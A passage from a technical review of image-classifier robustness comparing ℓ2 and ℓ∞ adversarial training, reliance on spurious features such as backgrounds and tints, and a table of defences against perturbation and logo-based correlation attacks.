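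The evidence for ℓ2 training is consistent across the tests and agrees with the theory. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed, since five or six models out of ten is about what we would expect if the training had no effect. In some larger networks, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory doesn't explain. The ℓ∞ results matter in practice because 166 of the 186 robust models that Bunzel compared belong to the ℓ∞ rankings. All the tests concern reliance on features already in a picture, so they don't directly measure how often an attack with a pasted logo would succeed.

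### Exceptions at small budgets

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied when perturbations in training reduce reliance on spurious features. They simplified adversarial training to two stages, training a linear classifier on clean data and then a second one on examples perturbed against the first. Each example had a core feature and a spurious feature. They varied how often the two features agreed and how clearly each one divided the examples into two clusters (its separability).

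They measured accuracy on balanced test data, where the spurious feature is useless. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the results depended on the data:

| Correlation between the spurious feature and the label | More separable feature | Effect of ℓ∞ perturbations on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Either, over a broad range | Can improve it |
| Strong | Core | Can improve it |
| Strong | Spurious | Can reduce it |

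Perturbations under the ℓ2 norm brought no consistent improvement. Results from experiments with artificial data matched the calculations, as did results from full adversarial training, which generates new perturbations at every step.

The study qualifies the findings of Moayeri and colleagues more than it contradicts them. Both found that ℓ∞ training does harm when the spurious feature is the stronger signal, whether strength means scale or separability. The exceptions also come from a very small budget of 0.01. The clusters lay 0.5 to 3 from the midpoint, so a change of that size covers at most 2% of the distance, and training with it would give little protection against a serious attack. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which row of the table applies.

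### Do defences against spurious features stop perturbations?

Researchers have studied much less whether defences against spurious correlations also protect against perturbations. Nobody seems to have run a full set of perturbation attacks on models trained with group DRO or with a retrained last layer. There is little reason to expect these models to resist much, because balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds leaves fine feather texture as predictive as before, and retraining the last layer doesn't change the earlier layers, which are sensitive to faint patterns.

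An experiment by Moayeri and colleagues suggests that removing a spurious feature could make perturbations more effective. They made most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes redder and most in the other five greener, then trained ordinary classifiers on the result. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the classifiers were under attack, provided the test pictures were tinted too. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unperturbed pictures.

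The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so an attacker within that budget couldn't erase it. It was a robust spurious feature, like a bold watermark. Relying on it helped protect the classifier against small perturbations, but an attacker free to tint the pictures could have exploited that reliance in a correlation attack.

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar effect with natural backgrounds. Models trained and tested on ImageNet-9 pictures with matching backgrounds were more accurate than models trained and tested on pictures with random ones, and the difference was nearly always larger under attack. Random backgrounds balance the data, so this is the closest available test of a balanced model against perturbations. But the two groups of models were also tested on different pictures, and pictures with random backgrounds are harder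 to classify even without an attack.

### Choosing defences

The second half of premise 3 is better supported than the first. Adversarial perturbations and spurious-correlation attacks can both exploit patterns in the training data, but the known training methods address one or the other, and improving robustness to one can reduce robustness to the other.

One method might still work against both kinds of attack. A developer could retrain the last layer of an adversarially trained network on balanced groups, or paste logos onto pictures during adversarial training. In the closest experiment to the second idea, Zimmerli and colleagues laid coloured geometric masks over half of the training pictures of three ResNet-50 classifiers. The classifiers learned to cope with masks of other shapes but not with masks in new colours. Training on a sample of logos might similarly fail to protect a model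 against logos that look different.

Each defence also makes assumptions about the attacker. The table includes the restrictions on access and queries for comparison:

| Defence | Effect on perturbations | Effect on correlation attacks | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fewer errors within the budget | Can increase reliance on backgrounds, mainly with ℓ2 training | Has the weights but keeps to the budget |
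| Certified smoothing | No change of answer within the proven size | None for logos, which exceed that size | Has the weights but keeps to the proven size |
| Auditing and balancing data | Little expected (barely tested) | Weakens links the developer has found | Uses a feature the developer has checked, with any level of access |
| Group DRO | Little expected (untested) | Reduces reliance on the attribute that defines the groups | Uses that attribute, with any level of access |
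| Retraining the last layer | Little expected (untested) | Reduces reliance on the features balanced in the retraining set | Uses one of those features, with any level of access |
| Artefact-aware prompting | None expected | Lowers success by up to 15% | Adds text or a logo that software can describe |
| Secret weights | Removes the exact gradient | Little | Can't obtain the weights or a close surrogate |
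| Labels only or random scores | More queries needed | None | Needs the target's scores to guide a search |
| Query limits and stateful detection | Higher cost for every picture | Higher cost once per artefact | Searches on the target, with few accounts |
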